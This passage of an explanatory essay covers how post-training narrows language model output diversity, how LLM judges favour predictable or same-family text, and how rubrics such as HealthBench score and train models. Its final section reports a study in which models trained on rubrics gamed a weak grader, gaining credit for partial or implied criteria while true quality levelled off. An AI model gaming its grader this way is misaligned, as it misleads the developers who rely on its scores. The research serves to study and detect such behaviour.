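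Most of the gain in win rate and loss of diversity came during fine-tuning. After that stage, Think's stories won 96.8 percent of comparisons and had lost 56 percent of the base model's diversity. The later stages reduced diversity by another 7 points and raised the win rate by half a point. The win rate had little room to rise, though, so it may not have reflected further improvements. Beating a base model is also a low standard, since base models aren't trained to follow a request for a story.

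The assistants' stories became more alike even though their wording became more varied. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, so someone who only counted phrases would have concluded that training had increased variety.

A person who wants one story is probably better off with the assistant. The loss of variety matters to someone who asks for 16 ideas, or to a magazine whose contributors all use the same model.

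### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers lose some unwanted variety. To separate this loss from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. The part of the drop in diversity that also appears among the correct answers is narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors.

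They report that narrowing accounted for 83 percent of the lost variety on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 57 to 64 percent in mathematics. On the coding tests, it accounted for 38 percent on MBPP and less than 10 percent on HumanEval.

These shares are rough. On MBPP, Instruct's average diversity fell by 0.222 among all answers and by 0.138 among correct ones, so narrowing would account for 62 percent of the loss rather than 38 percent. The researchers may have averaged over models or problems differently. By the same calculation, narrowing still accounts for nearly all of the loss on IFEval and only about a tenth on HumanEval, so the contrast between those tasks holds.

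On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning made Instruct's answers less varied while removing almost no errors. Fine-tuning had removed 39 percent of the base model's diversity, and preference training had restored 21 percentage points. Reinforcement learning then removed 37 points, while accuracy rose only from 77 to 80 percent. Diversity fell by 0.063 both among all answers and among correct ones, as one would expect if a verifiable reward reinforces the most common correct method. GSM8K was an extreme case, however. Without it, Instruct's average loss from reinforcement learning would have been about 2 percent instead of 5.

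*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) also found that GRPO reduced variety on GSM8K in three repeated runs, while fine-tuning a model on its own filtered answers increased it. Some of that increase may have come from mistakes, because each problem has one right answer and a less accurate model can give more distinct wrong ones.

Narrowing also reduces the benefit of trying a problem several times. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56 to 80 percent, but raised Think's only from 93.0 to 93.4 percent. Think had little room to improve, and its attempts were also too similar for voting to correct its errors.

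### A narrow default and a lost ability

A model that gives similar answers by default may still be able to give others on request. The Olmo 3 study tested one simple way to recover variety, which was to make Think answer without writing out its reasoning. The researchers conclude that this didn't help on any task. In their figures, however, variety roughly doubled on the three summarisation tasks, though summary quality fell sharply. On most other tasks variety changed little, and accuracy on mathematics and code dropped by 18 to 32 percentage points.

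The study didn't test whether the models could still express a particular view when asked. This matters most for PRISM, a set of questions about contested values, on which Think lost 78 percent of its diversity. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested this ability directly in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026). They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained models to favour one side, then told them to answer from each side in turn.

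Under supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt didn't specify a view. With further training, they also became worse at taking the opposing side when told to. The same happened with DPO and with reinforcement learning, and a weaker KL penalty made it worse. The ability to take the opposing side also declined, though later, when the models answered in their own words.

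Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. In most cases, the models could no longer recognise which of the two answers matched the view in the instruction. Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained Llama 3.1 to recognise the matching answer. Its ability to take either side rose from near zero to over 90 percent on new questions, and the model mostly kept its trained default. The recognition questions were worded much like the test instructions, so some of the recovery may come from practice with that wording.

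Developers of real assistants train on many values at once, so the loss may be smaller outside this experiment. But the recovery shows that a developer can restore a model's ability to express other views without making its default answers more varied. A diversity score computed from repeated answers to a neutral prompt would not reflect this improvement.

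## Language models as judges of stories and research ideas

The evidence that Olmo 3's assistants write better stories than their base model came from another language model judging them. If model judges favour predictable writing for its own sake, as human raters may, they will overrate predictable stories, and developers who train on their judgments will make their models' writing more predictable.

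### Metrics that reward predictable text by design

Some automatic metrics use typicality itself as the score. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, proposed grading a text by how probable it is under BART, an older language model. They reasoned that a model trained to produce summaries or translations should find a good one easy to produce. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes the score as an average over the text's N tokens:

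(1/N) Σ log p(y_t | y_<t, r)

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t are the tokens before it, and r is a text the model reads first, such as the article to summarise or a human-written reference summary. If each token of a river metaphor has a probability of 0.4, the metaphor scores −0.92. A pickpocket metaphor whose tokens each have a probability of 0.2 scores lower, at −1.61, even if every reader prefers it.

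This score is norm-referenced, with the model's training text as the norm group. It rewards writing that resembles that text, so a writer loses points for using a better phrase than the one the model predicts.

That does little harm when the source largely determines what a good output contains. Yuan and colleagues tested their metric on translation, summarisation and turning data into sentences, and it beat the best existing metrics in 16 of 22 settings. A translation that is probable given the original sentence is often accurate. A request for a metaphor about time narrows down the output much less, so the score depends more on how probable the model rates the wording in general.

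The score also depends on which model computes it. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) compared 20 such scorers on summaries of news articles. Scorers tended to give inflated marks to summaries from the model they were built on, especially when they had no human reference to compare with. Scorers based on BART favoured BART's summaries, and those based on T5, another older model, favoured T5's.

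### Do judges overrate text they find predictable?

Two studies found that model judges rewarded probable wording, although nothing in the procedure of reading a text and giving a verdict forces them to. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, reported that judges preferred summaries with lower perplexity. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that judges built on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored probable texts higher than humans did, and improbable texts lower.

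Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used this tendency to explain why some judges favour their own answers. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that people had already voted on. GPT-4's choice matched the voters' 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's.

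The researchers then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six models they could test this way favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than voters did, and so did all the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they added later. For most models, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges may favour their own answers simply because they find them predictable. They couldn't check this for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because they had no access to its probabilities.

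Human votes are an imperfect baseline for this comparison. Suppose the more predictable answer is better in 80 percent of a group of pairs. A perfect judge would choose it 80 percent of the time. If a fifth of voters click at random, people would choose it only 74 percent of the time, and the perfect judge would look biased toward predictable answers. Random votes could matter for a strong judge, but they are a less likely explanation for the apparent bias of Vicuna 7B, an early small model that probably made many random errors itself.

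Later studies support a link with predictability but not the idea that it explains everything. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 verdicts from four model families, with no model judging its own text. Judges from the same family as a response gave it 6.7 percentage points more support than other judges did. They also assigned same-family text about twice the probability per token. Adjusting for predictability reduced the same-family effect by 61 percent, though Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove predictability caused the effect.

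Other results fit less well. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own outputs when all the outputs being compared were highly predictable to them. The effect was clear on coding tasks but tiny on health questions. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge's choices between English and Chinese answers correlated at only −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, so that difference accounts for 9 to 16 percent of the variation. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in blind judging after controlling for quality and each judge's severity.

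Stories should be a harder test, because surprise can make a story better. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had Llama 3.3 score 100 stories by people and 100 by recent models on eleven qualities. Less predictable stories tended to score lower on all eleven, including originality and surprise.

Much of that pattern may come from the difference between the two groups of stories. The judge gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, while the human stories averaged 4.90. Human readers saw no clear difference, with averages of 3.27 and 3.16. Among the AI stories alone, the link with predictability was very weak and reversed. The link remained among the human stories, but readers also tended to rate the less predictable ones lower, so the judge may have been right about some of them.

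### Does training change the judge as well as the writer?

All of these studies examined finished models, so they can't show whether post-training gave the judges their preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (September 2026) tested this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models through their training. OLMo-2 has a base model and versions saved after fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Zephyr starts from the base model Mistral 7B and has versions saved after fine-tuning and DPO.

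Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made. The other family's base model then measured each story's surprise, which is its typicality with the sign reversed. The prompt came before the story in the base model's input, because otherwise short stories look surprising just because they are short.

The trained models wrote more predictable stories than their base models. OLMo-2's stories were 7.0 to 9.2 percent less surprising per token, and Zephyr's were 24 to 25 percent less. Fine-tuning raised the typical probability of a token in Zephyr's stories from about 12 percent to 21 percent. In both families, nearly all of the change happened during fine-tuning, the stage at which Olmo 3 lost much of its variety.

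The researchers tested each model as a judge by showing it two stories from the other model family and reading the probabilities it gave to the answers "A" and "B". This works even for a base model that can't follow instructions. They averaged the results over both orders of the stories so that a bias toward answering "A" wouldn't count as a preference.

They first checked that each judge could tell a story from nonsense. It compared 60 stories with copies that contained the same words in random order, and it passed if it chose the real story at least 80 percent of the time. Each judge then compared 200 pairs of real stories, and the researchers fitted the equation

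p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

where p is the probability of choosing the first story. Including length matters because judges often prefer longer stories, which could otherwise look like a preference about predictability. A negative b means that the judge favours the more predictable of two equally long stories.

| Judge | b when asked which is "better" | Chose the real story as "better" | Chose the real story as "more creative" |
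|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 after fine-tuning | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr after fine-tuning | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr after DPO | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

The pairs of stories that OLMo-2 judged differed in surprise by 0.40 on average. For a pair with that difference, the base model favoured the more predictable story by about 2.3 percentage points and the final model by about 2.8, so training added about half a point. Zephyr's estimated preference for predictable stories fell with training. No judge's estimated preference grew by as much as one point, though the 95 percent upper bound on the growth was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in surprise.

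These results don't contradict Wataoka and colleagues. Their judges could have acquired a preference for predictable text in pretraining, and OLMo-2's base model was the only judge here that clearly preferred such text.

A preference this small would hardly affect a leaderboard, but training could amplify it, as it does a majority's preference. If a judge chooses the predictable story 52.3 percent of the time, training on its choices with a β of 0.1 would multiply that story's odds by about 2.5. At 55 percent, which the upper bound allows, training would multiply the odds by 7.4.

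Asking which story was more "creative" caused a larger problem. Both base models passed the check, but every trained judge failed it. Most trained judges tended to answer "A" regardless of the stories' order. The fine-tuned Zephyr model chose the scrambled text 87 percent of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". On this question, the trained judges also favoured longer stories more than their base models did.

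The study used only two families of 7-billion-parameter models and ten prompts, so larger judges may behave differently. The "better" question was also ungrammatical ("The more better response is"), although the two fine-tuned judges passed the check with corrected wording too. A more serious limit is that each pair compared stories from two different training stages. Models from later stages wrote more predictable stories, so a judge that preferred those stories for other reasons would appear to prefer predictability.

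The researchers tried to remove this problem by generating pairs of stories with a single model. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story didn't make its stories less predictable. Raising the temperature did, but it also produced a story in which a river is on a map, then hasn't existed for centuries, then has just been erased. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. A judge that made the same choices might simply be choosing the more coherent stories.

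### Originality as rarity

Psychologists have long included a score for atypical answers in creativity tests. In the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a person gives many answers to an open question, and an answer earns a point for originality if it isn't on a list of common ones. Bahar, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Originality in Mathematical Problem-Solving*, describe this as norm-referenced scoring because the list comes from the answers of a large earlier sample. Other tests compare each answer with those of the current participants. *Automated Graphic Divergent Thinking Assessment* lists two common rules for doing this. One gives a point to an answer that only one participant gave, and the other to an answer that fewer than 5 percent gave.

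The two rules can give the same metaphor different scores, and under each rule the score can change from one group to another even though the metaphor is equally good. If 3 of 200 people compare time to a pickpocket, the answer earns a point under the 5 percent rule but not under the uniqueness rule. If 1 of 20 people does so, it earns a point under the uniqueness rule but just misses the 5 percent threshold.

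A rarity score is norm-referenced, but it rewards people for avoiding the typical answer. Unlike a rank by quality, it gives them no reason to write a better answer if a stranger one would score as well. The norm can also change, because if everyone learns that mentioning pickpockets earns points, that answer becomes common and stops earning them. Bahar and colleagues add that lists of common answers go out of date and may not suit another culture or age group.

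Rarity is somewhat related to creativity. In *Mathematical Creativity in Adults*, rarity correlated with raters' judgments of creativity at 0.29 to 0.47. Answers that raters found very creative were almost always rare, but many rare answers got low ratings. Scoring by rarity can also miss originality in how someone develops a common idea. *Evaluating the predictive validity of four divergent thinking tasks* gives the example of an ingenious way to make a picnic blanket clean itself, which earns no extra points if self-cleaning blankets are a common suggestion.

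Bahar and colleagues propose scoring originality against fixed criteria instead. They count a mathematical solution as original if it is valid and goes beyond the routine methods for the student's grade. A student then gets credit for such a solution even if half the class finds it too. But the criterion still contains a norm, since someone has to know which methods are routine. Some norm would be hard to avoid, because an idea can only be new compared with existing ideas.

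### Why rare wording is a poor guide

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested whether phrase rarity identifies creative writing. They took 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and had two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, write 50 passages on the same subjects. They estimated how rare each phrase was by searching for word sequences in the models' training data, which runs to trillions of tokens.

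Twenty-six professional writers then read the passages closely. For each highlighted phrase, they decided whether it made sense by itself, whether it fitted its context and whether it was novel. A phrase counted as creative only if it met all three requirements.

Rarer phrases were more likely to be creative, and each increase of one standard deviation in rarity nearly doubled the odds. Yet the writers considered only about 9 percent of the rarest quarter of phrases creative. This share was low partly because they marked only about 7 percent of all phrases as novel. Even if the rarest quarter had contained every novel phrase, most of it would have been uncreative.

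The creative phrases that the measure missed are stronger evidence against it. About a quarter of the creative phrases had below-average rarity, including "Even when you're here, you're not here", which uses ordinary words to describe a failing relationship. In a smaller follow-up test, GPT-5 wrote of a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs". The wording was very rare but made no sense in context.

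The rarer a phrase written by the open models OLMo and OLMo-2, the less likely it was to fit its context, while human phrases showed no such pattern. A developer who rewarded these models for rare wording would therefore risk getting more nonsense. Tutone and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.07) between readers' creativity ratings and an index based on rare word sequences.

Saakyan and colleagues had better results with model judges. On separate writing samples, a judge's novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences more closely than the measure based on word sequences did. A judge can at least assess whether an unusual phrase makes sense.

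### Too many middling scores for research ideas

Judges of research ideas have a different problem, which involves how they use a scale. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) gave six models ideas from a collection of 1,381, each with summaries of related work and a novelty score based on human judgments. Each level of the scale has a written description. A score of 1 means everything in the idea already exists, 3 means it may combine known approaches in a new way, and 5 means it is highly innovative and may open new directions.

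The models gave too many scores in the middle of the scale, mostly 3 and 4. Five of the six, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, never correctly gave a 1 or a 5. The models' written reasons were much better, covering roughly 60 to 80 percent of the points human experts made about what was old and new in each idea.

A middling score is a safe choice for an uncertain judge. If an idea is equally likely to deserve any score from 1 to 5, a judge that gives it a 3 will be wrong by 1.2 points on average, while one that gives it a 5 will be wrong by 2. The models may have learned this caution, although the study doesn't test its source.

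Pulling scores toward the middle of a fixed scale is different from rewarding typical ideas. Suppose three ideas deserve 1, 3 and 5, and a cautious judge gives them 2, 3 and 4. The most novel idea still gets the highest score, and GRPO would produce the same training signal from both sets of scores. But if the judge gives all three ideas a 3, the novel idea earns no more reward than the derivative one.

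Ranking the three ideas would avoid this problem, because the judge couldn't place them all in the middle. But a ranking doesn't show whether even the top idea is novel, and when a judge compares two texts, their order can affect the result. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges picked a different winner in 55.4 percent of pairs when the two responses swapped places.

Schopf and colleagues kept the fixed scale but changed how they got a score from the judge. The model reasoned about an idea using only written descriptions of the levels, without numbers. A simple classifier, trained on human scores, then predicted the level from the model's internal activations at the end of its reasoning. Across nine open models, this method beat the best competing one by an average of 22.3 percent on a measure that weights all five levels equally. Most of the models could now identify some ideas at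 both the lowest and highest levels.

The researchers take this as evidence that the models could judge novelty more accurately than their scores showed. That is plausible, but the classifier had also learned from the human scores how often people use each level. Models fine-tuned on human scores could have learned this too, yet they did less well, so it probably doesn't explain the gain by itself. Accuracy was still low, at 20 to 25 out of 100 on the same measure, and all the ideas came from machine learning.

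Language models don't always give scores near the middle of the scale. In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 gave all 100 AI stories the top score for originality, so its scores couldn't identify the best ones. Ranking the stories would have forced it to separate them, but the ranking might not have been very useful, since its scores for the human stories, which did vary, agreed only weakly with readers' ratings of creativity.

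## Scoring with rubrics, from HealthBench to training rewards

If a developer asks a model judge only how good a response is, the score can depend heavily on the judge's preferences. A rubric reduces this dependence by having the judge answer a series of yes-or-no questions instead. One widely used example is HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025 to test how well models handle questions about health.

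### How HealthBench scores a response

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and the model under test answers the last message in each. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for these answers, according to *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The criteria cover qualities such as accuracy, safety, completeness and clear communication, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. They also cover whether an answer tells people to seek care when they need it.

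Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. The median summary had 12 criteria, and about 30 percent of all the criteria described something to avoid.

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and a grader model decides whether the response meets it. The score for a conversation is the total for the criteria met, divided by the most points a response could earn. Suppose a parent asks about a two-year-old's fever:

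| Criterion | Points | Does the response meet it? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that need urgent care | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Asks how long the fever has lasted | +5 | No | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends aspirin, which is unsafe for small children | −6 | Yes | −6 |

The response earns 4 of 15 possible points, for a score of 0.27. Without the aspirin it would earn 10 of 15, or 0.67. A response that only recommended aspirin would score −0.40. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) notes that a single conversation can score below 0, and that only the average over all conversations has a floor of 0.

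The score is criterion-referenced, so 0.27 stays 0.27 however well other models answer the parent.

### How far graders agree

The criteria are fixed, but people still disagree about whether a response meets them. OpenAI released 29,511 examples for checking graders. For each example, two to five physicians judged whether a response met one of the consensus criteria.

*MeditronFO* (2026) measured agreement on this set with macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well a grader identifies met and unmet criteria. A perfect grader scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 at best. Physicians scored 0.672 against each other. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

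Two graders can each agree reasonably well with physicians and still produce different scores. OpenAI's original grader was GPT-4.1. When *MeditronFO* used Gemma-4-31B to grade OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b, the score was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's figure on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on a subset of hard conversations, and 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria.

This makes it difficult to say how much models have improved. A 2025 chart from OpenAI gives GPT-4o 32.0 percent and the reasoning model o3 59.8 percent. On the hard subset, GPT-4o scored 0 and o3 31.6. The highest score listed in LLMReference's *HealthBench* is 57.0, from OpenAI's June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6. That score is adjusted for response length, and the raw score was 55.6. The lower score doesn't establish that the newer model is worse than o3, because LLMReference doesn't record which grader produced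 it.

### Different responses with full marks

One better answer to the parent is a numbered list of warning signs followed by a question about how long the fever has lasted. Another describes the coming night hour by hour, mentions each warning sign at the point where the parent might notice it, and ends with the same question. Both use plain language and neither recommends aspirin, so both earn 15 of 15.

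The rubric scores both answers equally, so the rest of training determines which one the model keeps writing. The answer it already writes more often has the advantage, as with equally correct solutions to a mathematics problem.

A minor criterion can also determine which answer the model learns to give. If the physicians add one point for a numbered list, the hour-by-hour answer's score drops to 15 of 16, and training with a small β could amplify the difference until the model almost never gives that answer.

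The more detailed a rubric is, the less freedom it leaves. Gunjal and colleagues describe a rubric for a question about a patient who needs sodium bicarbonate for a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It requires a particular formula, the multiplication 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780, the patient's test results and a first dose of about 150 units. Two answers with full marks could differ in wording but in little else. That's sensible for a dose calculation, where variety has no benefit. A rubric that specified the plot of a short story in this much detail would make the stories alike, even though they weren't scored against each other.

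### Using rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a model as well as to test it. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, then had a language model read a reference answer to each question and write a rubric. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria. Each criterion is essential (weighted 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9).

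The model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o mini scored them against the rubric. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compared each response's score with those of the other 15.

"Rubrics as Rewards" scores responses in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge decides on each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights of the criteria met. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall, although it gives some discretion back to the judge.

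In one experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
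| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone raised the score by about 8 points, and the two together raised it by 12. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the judge better information, which a developer can also do without a rubric. Model-written rubrics worked about as well as human ones if the model had seen a good answer. In a separate comparison, rubrics written for each question did better than one generic list of criteria for every question.

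HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it grades answers with rubrics, and the model was trained on rubrics. GPT-4o mini also graded the finished models in the main comparison, so a model that had learned to exploit its mistakes would still have benefited from them. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, avoids both problems. On it, rubric training improved on training with simple ratings by up to 7 percent, compared with up to 31 percent on HealthBench.

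These baselines are judges that give a single score. Gunjal and colleagues argue that rubrics should also avoid the superficial preferences of reward models, but their comparison didn't include a reward model trained on human choices.

### What researchers have measured about variety

Rubric studies usually report quality rather than variety. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It addresses a weakness of ordinary rubric training, in which GRPO has almost nothing to reinforce if the model almost never writes a response that meets a criterion.

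Hou and colleagues look for the important criteria that a model keeps missing. They multiply each criterion's weight by the number of responses that miss it. A criterion with a weight of 5 that six of eight responses miss gets a priority of 30, while one with a weight of 3 that all eight miss gets 24. The researchers add the highest-priority criteria to the prompt as hints and have the model answer again. They keep the new responses that score above the average of the original ones, then train the model to write such responses without the hints. Partway through training, they stop giving hints.

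To measure variety in creative writing, they assessed each prompt's six responses as a group on five aspects of diversity. The trained model scored 5.8 percent higher than the starting model, Qwen3-4B. Quality also rose, whereas ordinary rubric training made the writing less coherent and weakened its style. With a larger model, the new method beat both the untrained model and ordinary rubric training by 6.0 points on a creative writing benchmark, so ordinary rubric training seems to have added nothing there.

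The result shows that a developer can train on rubrics and end up with slightly more variety than before, but the hints may have preserved that variety rather than the rubric, because the hints were designed to draw out responses that the model rarely wrote. The starting model was also a finished assistant, so it had probably already lost much of its base model's variety.

The rubric studies covered here can't establish whether rubrics preserve more variety than preferences do, because none of them includes a fair test. Such a test would train copies of one model with the same prompts, algorithm and KL penalty, some on rubric scores and others on scores from a preference-based reward model, and then compare the variety of their responses at equal quality.

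### Rubrics learned from preferences

Rubrics and preferences also differ less when developers derive one from the other. A rubric for a language model can be based on what most raters like, just as school standards are often based on what typical pupils can do.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) derives rubrics from human preferences for image generation and editing. A model looks at two images, one of which people preferred, and writes a rubric that explains the choice. A judge then uses the rubric to choose between the same two images. If the judge doesn't pick the one people preferred, the model revises the rubric, and the researchers discard rubrics that keep failing. Another model merges the remaining rubrics into one.

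Suppose someone applied this procedure to metaphors about time, and most raters preferred the river to the glacier. The check would keep the criterion "uses an image that readers recognise at once" and reject "uses an image that readers haven't met before". The finished rubric would reward the majority's taste, even though it would look like an independent standard.

Rubrics of this kind made three model judges 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points more accurate at predicting people's choices across four preference datasets. But the training reward still comes from a comparison. The judge uses the rubric to choose between two images from the model being trained, and the winner gets a fixed reward while the loser gets a fixed penalty.

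In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a separate rubric for each research question. They collected 5,651 pairs of reports and had three experts choose the better report in each pair. The main part of the model's reward was +1 if the majority's choice scored higher under its rubric, and −1 otherwise. Smaller parts depended on the rubric's format and on another model's evaluation of it.

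On new pairs of reports, a general rubric written by people picked the preferred one 48.8 percent of the time, no better than chance. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without this training reached 60.8 percent, and those from the best trained rubric writer reached 65.7 percent. Rubrics from trained writers also produced better research assistants. On a benchmark of research reports, one system scored 49.3 after training on these rubrics and 43.4 after training on GPT-5's rubrics.

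Any two of the experts agreed on 71.4 percent of pairs, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit for a rubric. The real limit is probably higher, because a majority vote of three experts is more reliable than one expert's choice. If every expert independently picked the better report 83 percent of the time, two experts would agree about 71 percent of the time. A rubric that always identified the better report would then match the majority in 92 percent of pairs.

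But that calculation assumes that one report in each pair is better. The experts were unanimous on only 57.8 percent of pairs, and the rubric writer's reward treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. On the arts and daily life, where agreement was lower than on law and science, a dissenting expert may simply have had a different idea of a good report, which the resulting rubric would leave out.

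### A rubric that rewards resemblance

A criterion can also reward typicality directly. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) had legal experts help build rubrics that score the legal content, reasoning and style of Chinese legal writing. The style score measures how closely a response matches a collection of 1,000 real court judgments.

One component compares a response's sentence lengths with those in the court judgments, which average 64.7 Chinese characters. If two responses vary equally in sentence length, one that averages 50 characters loses as much as one that averages 79.4, because both are 14.7 characters from the norm. A writer who made judgments clearer by using shorter sentences would lose points for it.

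This is a norm-referenced score inside a rubric. It suits Cai and colleagues' purpose because courts have conventions that a legal drafter usually has good reason to follow, but it would be a bad way to score an essay or a joke. The authentic text also scored better on style than a model's imitation 79 percent of the time.

### When responses tie

Rubrics often give the same score to responses of different quality. With four equally weighted pass/fail criteria, for instance, only five scores are possible. When every response in a group gets the same score, GRPO has no reward signal to train on from that group.

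Cai and colleagues responded by turning their scores back into preferences. They scored responses from five models, paired higher-scoring responses with lower-scoring ones to the same question, and trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the pairs. A reward model returns a continuous number, so it can separate two responses with the same rubric score.

To test this, they had each scorer pick the best of five models' answers to legal questions. The average answer scored 49.6 on the test of legal content, compared with 60.3 for answers picked by the rubric and 66.3 for those picked by the corresponding reward model. The test checks things such as the correct criminal charge, so the reward model's finer distinctions probably reflect real quality to some extent. The rubric can't have supplied them directly, because it scored those responses equally. The reward model must have extrapolated from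 pairs with a clear winner, which is also how reward models learn shortcuts such as favoring lists.

Another drawback of the conversion is that a Bradley–Terry reward doesn't show how much of the rubric a response met. Skywork-Qwen, a general reward model trained on preference data, scored slightly higher on the same test, at 68.0, without any legal rubric.

Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, used one set of rubric scores both ways while training models to use software tools safely. GRPO on the scores themselves cut the average risk score of Qwen3-8B from 52.7 to 15.9. DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses cut it only to 37.6 and harmed the model's ability to use tools more. However, the algorithms also differ in other ways. GRPO used new responses as the model changed, while DPO used pairs collected beforehand.

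### What a total hides

Adding up criteria can also create ties. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to accuracy and completeness. One response meets every accuracy criterion and half of the completeness criteria, and another does the reverse. Both score 0.75, so training reinforces them equally, although a patient would probably be safer with the more accurate one.

A response with the wrong answer can even get a higher total than one with the right answer. Under Gunjal and colleagues' weights, the criteria in the bicarbonate example add up to 5.3. A short response that only applies the formula and gives the right dose scores 2 of 5.3, or 0.38. A long response that gives the wrong dose but meets every other criterion scores 4.3, or 0.81. RUBAS guards against this by letting its designers mark a criterion as non-negotiable. A response that violates such a criterion gets a penalty score for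 that whole part of the rubric.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much detail is lost in a total score. The study sorted HealthBench's criteria into five classes: accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Qwen3-4B then wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The total scores had a variance of 0.10, while the scores within single classes had variances from 0.16 to 0.20. The total varies less because a response that is strong in one class is often weaker in another, so the differences partly cancel out.

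Their remedy is to train on the classes one at a time. On each of four sizes of Qwen3, this raised HealthBench scores by 0.011 to 0.026 over training on the total. The gains are small, but each result is an average of five training runs.

Lan and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the larger variance. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so scaling every difference by the same factor leaves the training signal unchanged. A more likely benefit is that separate classes order the responses differently. When only accuracy counts, the accurate response in the earlier example gets a higher reward than the complete one.

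### Higher scores without better answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on rubrics really improve. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model, on medical and scientific questions. The grader was GPT-4o mini in some runs and the more accurate gpt-oss-120b in others. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which were not used in training, checked the results.

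With the weaker grader, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The researchers looked at criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. All three panel members rejected 39 percent of these new credits early in medical training and 65 percent by the end. With the stronger grader, the share they rejected stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

The two graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Sometimes a grader gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion. For example, a model could earn full credit for "lists the warning signs and says how quickly to seek care" with the list alone. The graders also gave credit for points the response only implied, and accepted related points in place of the required ones. The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

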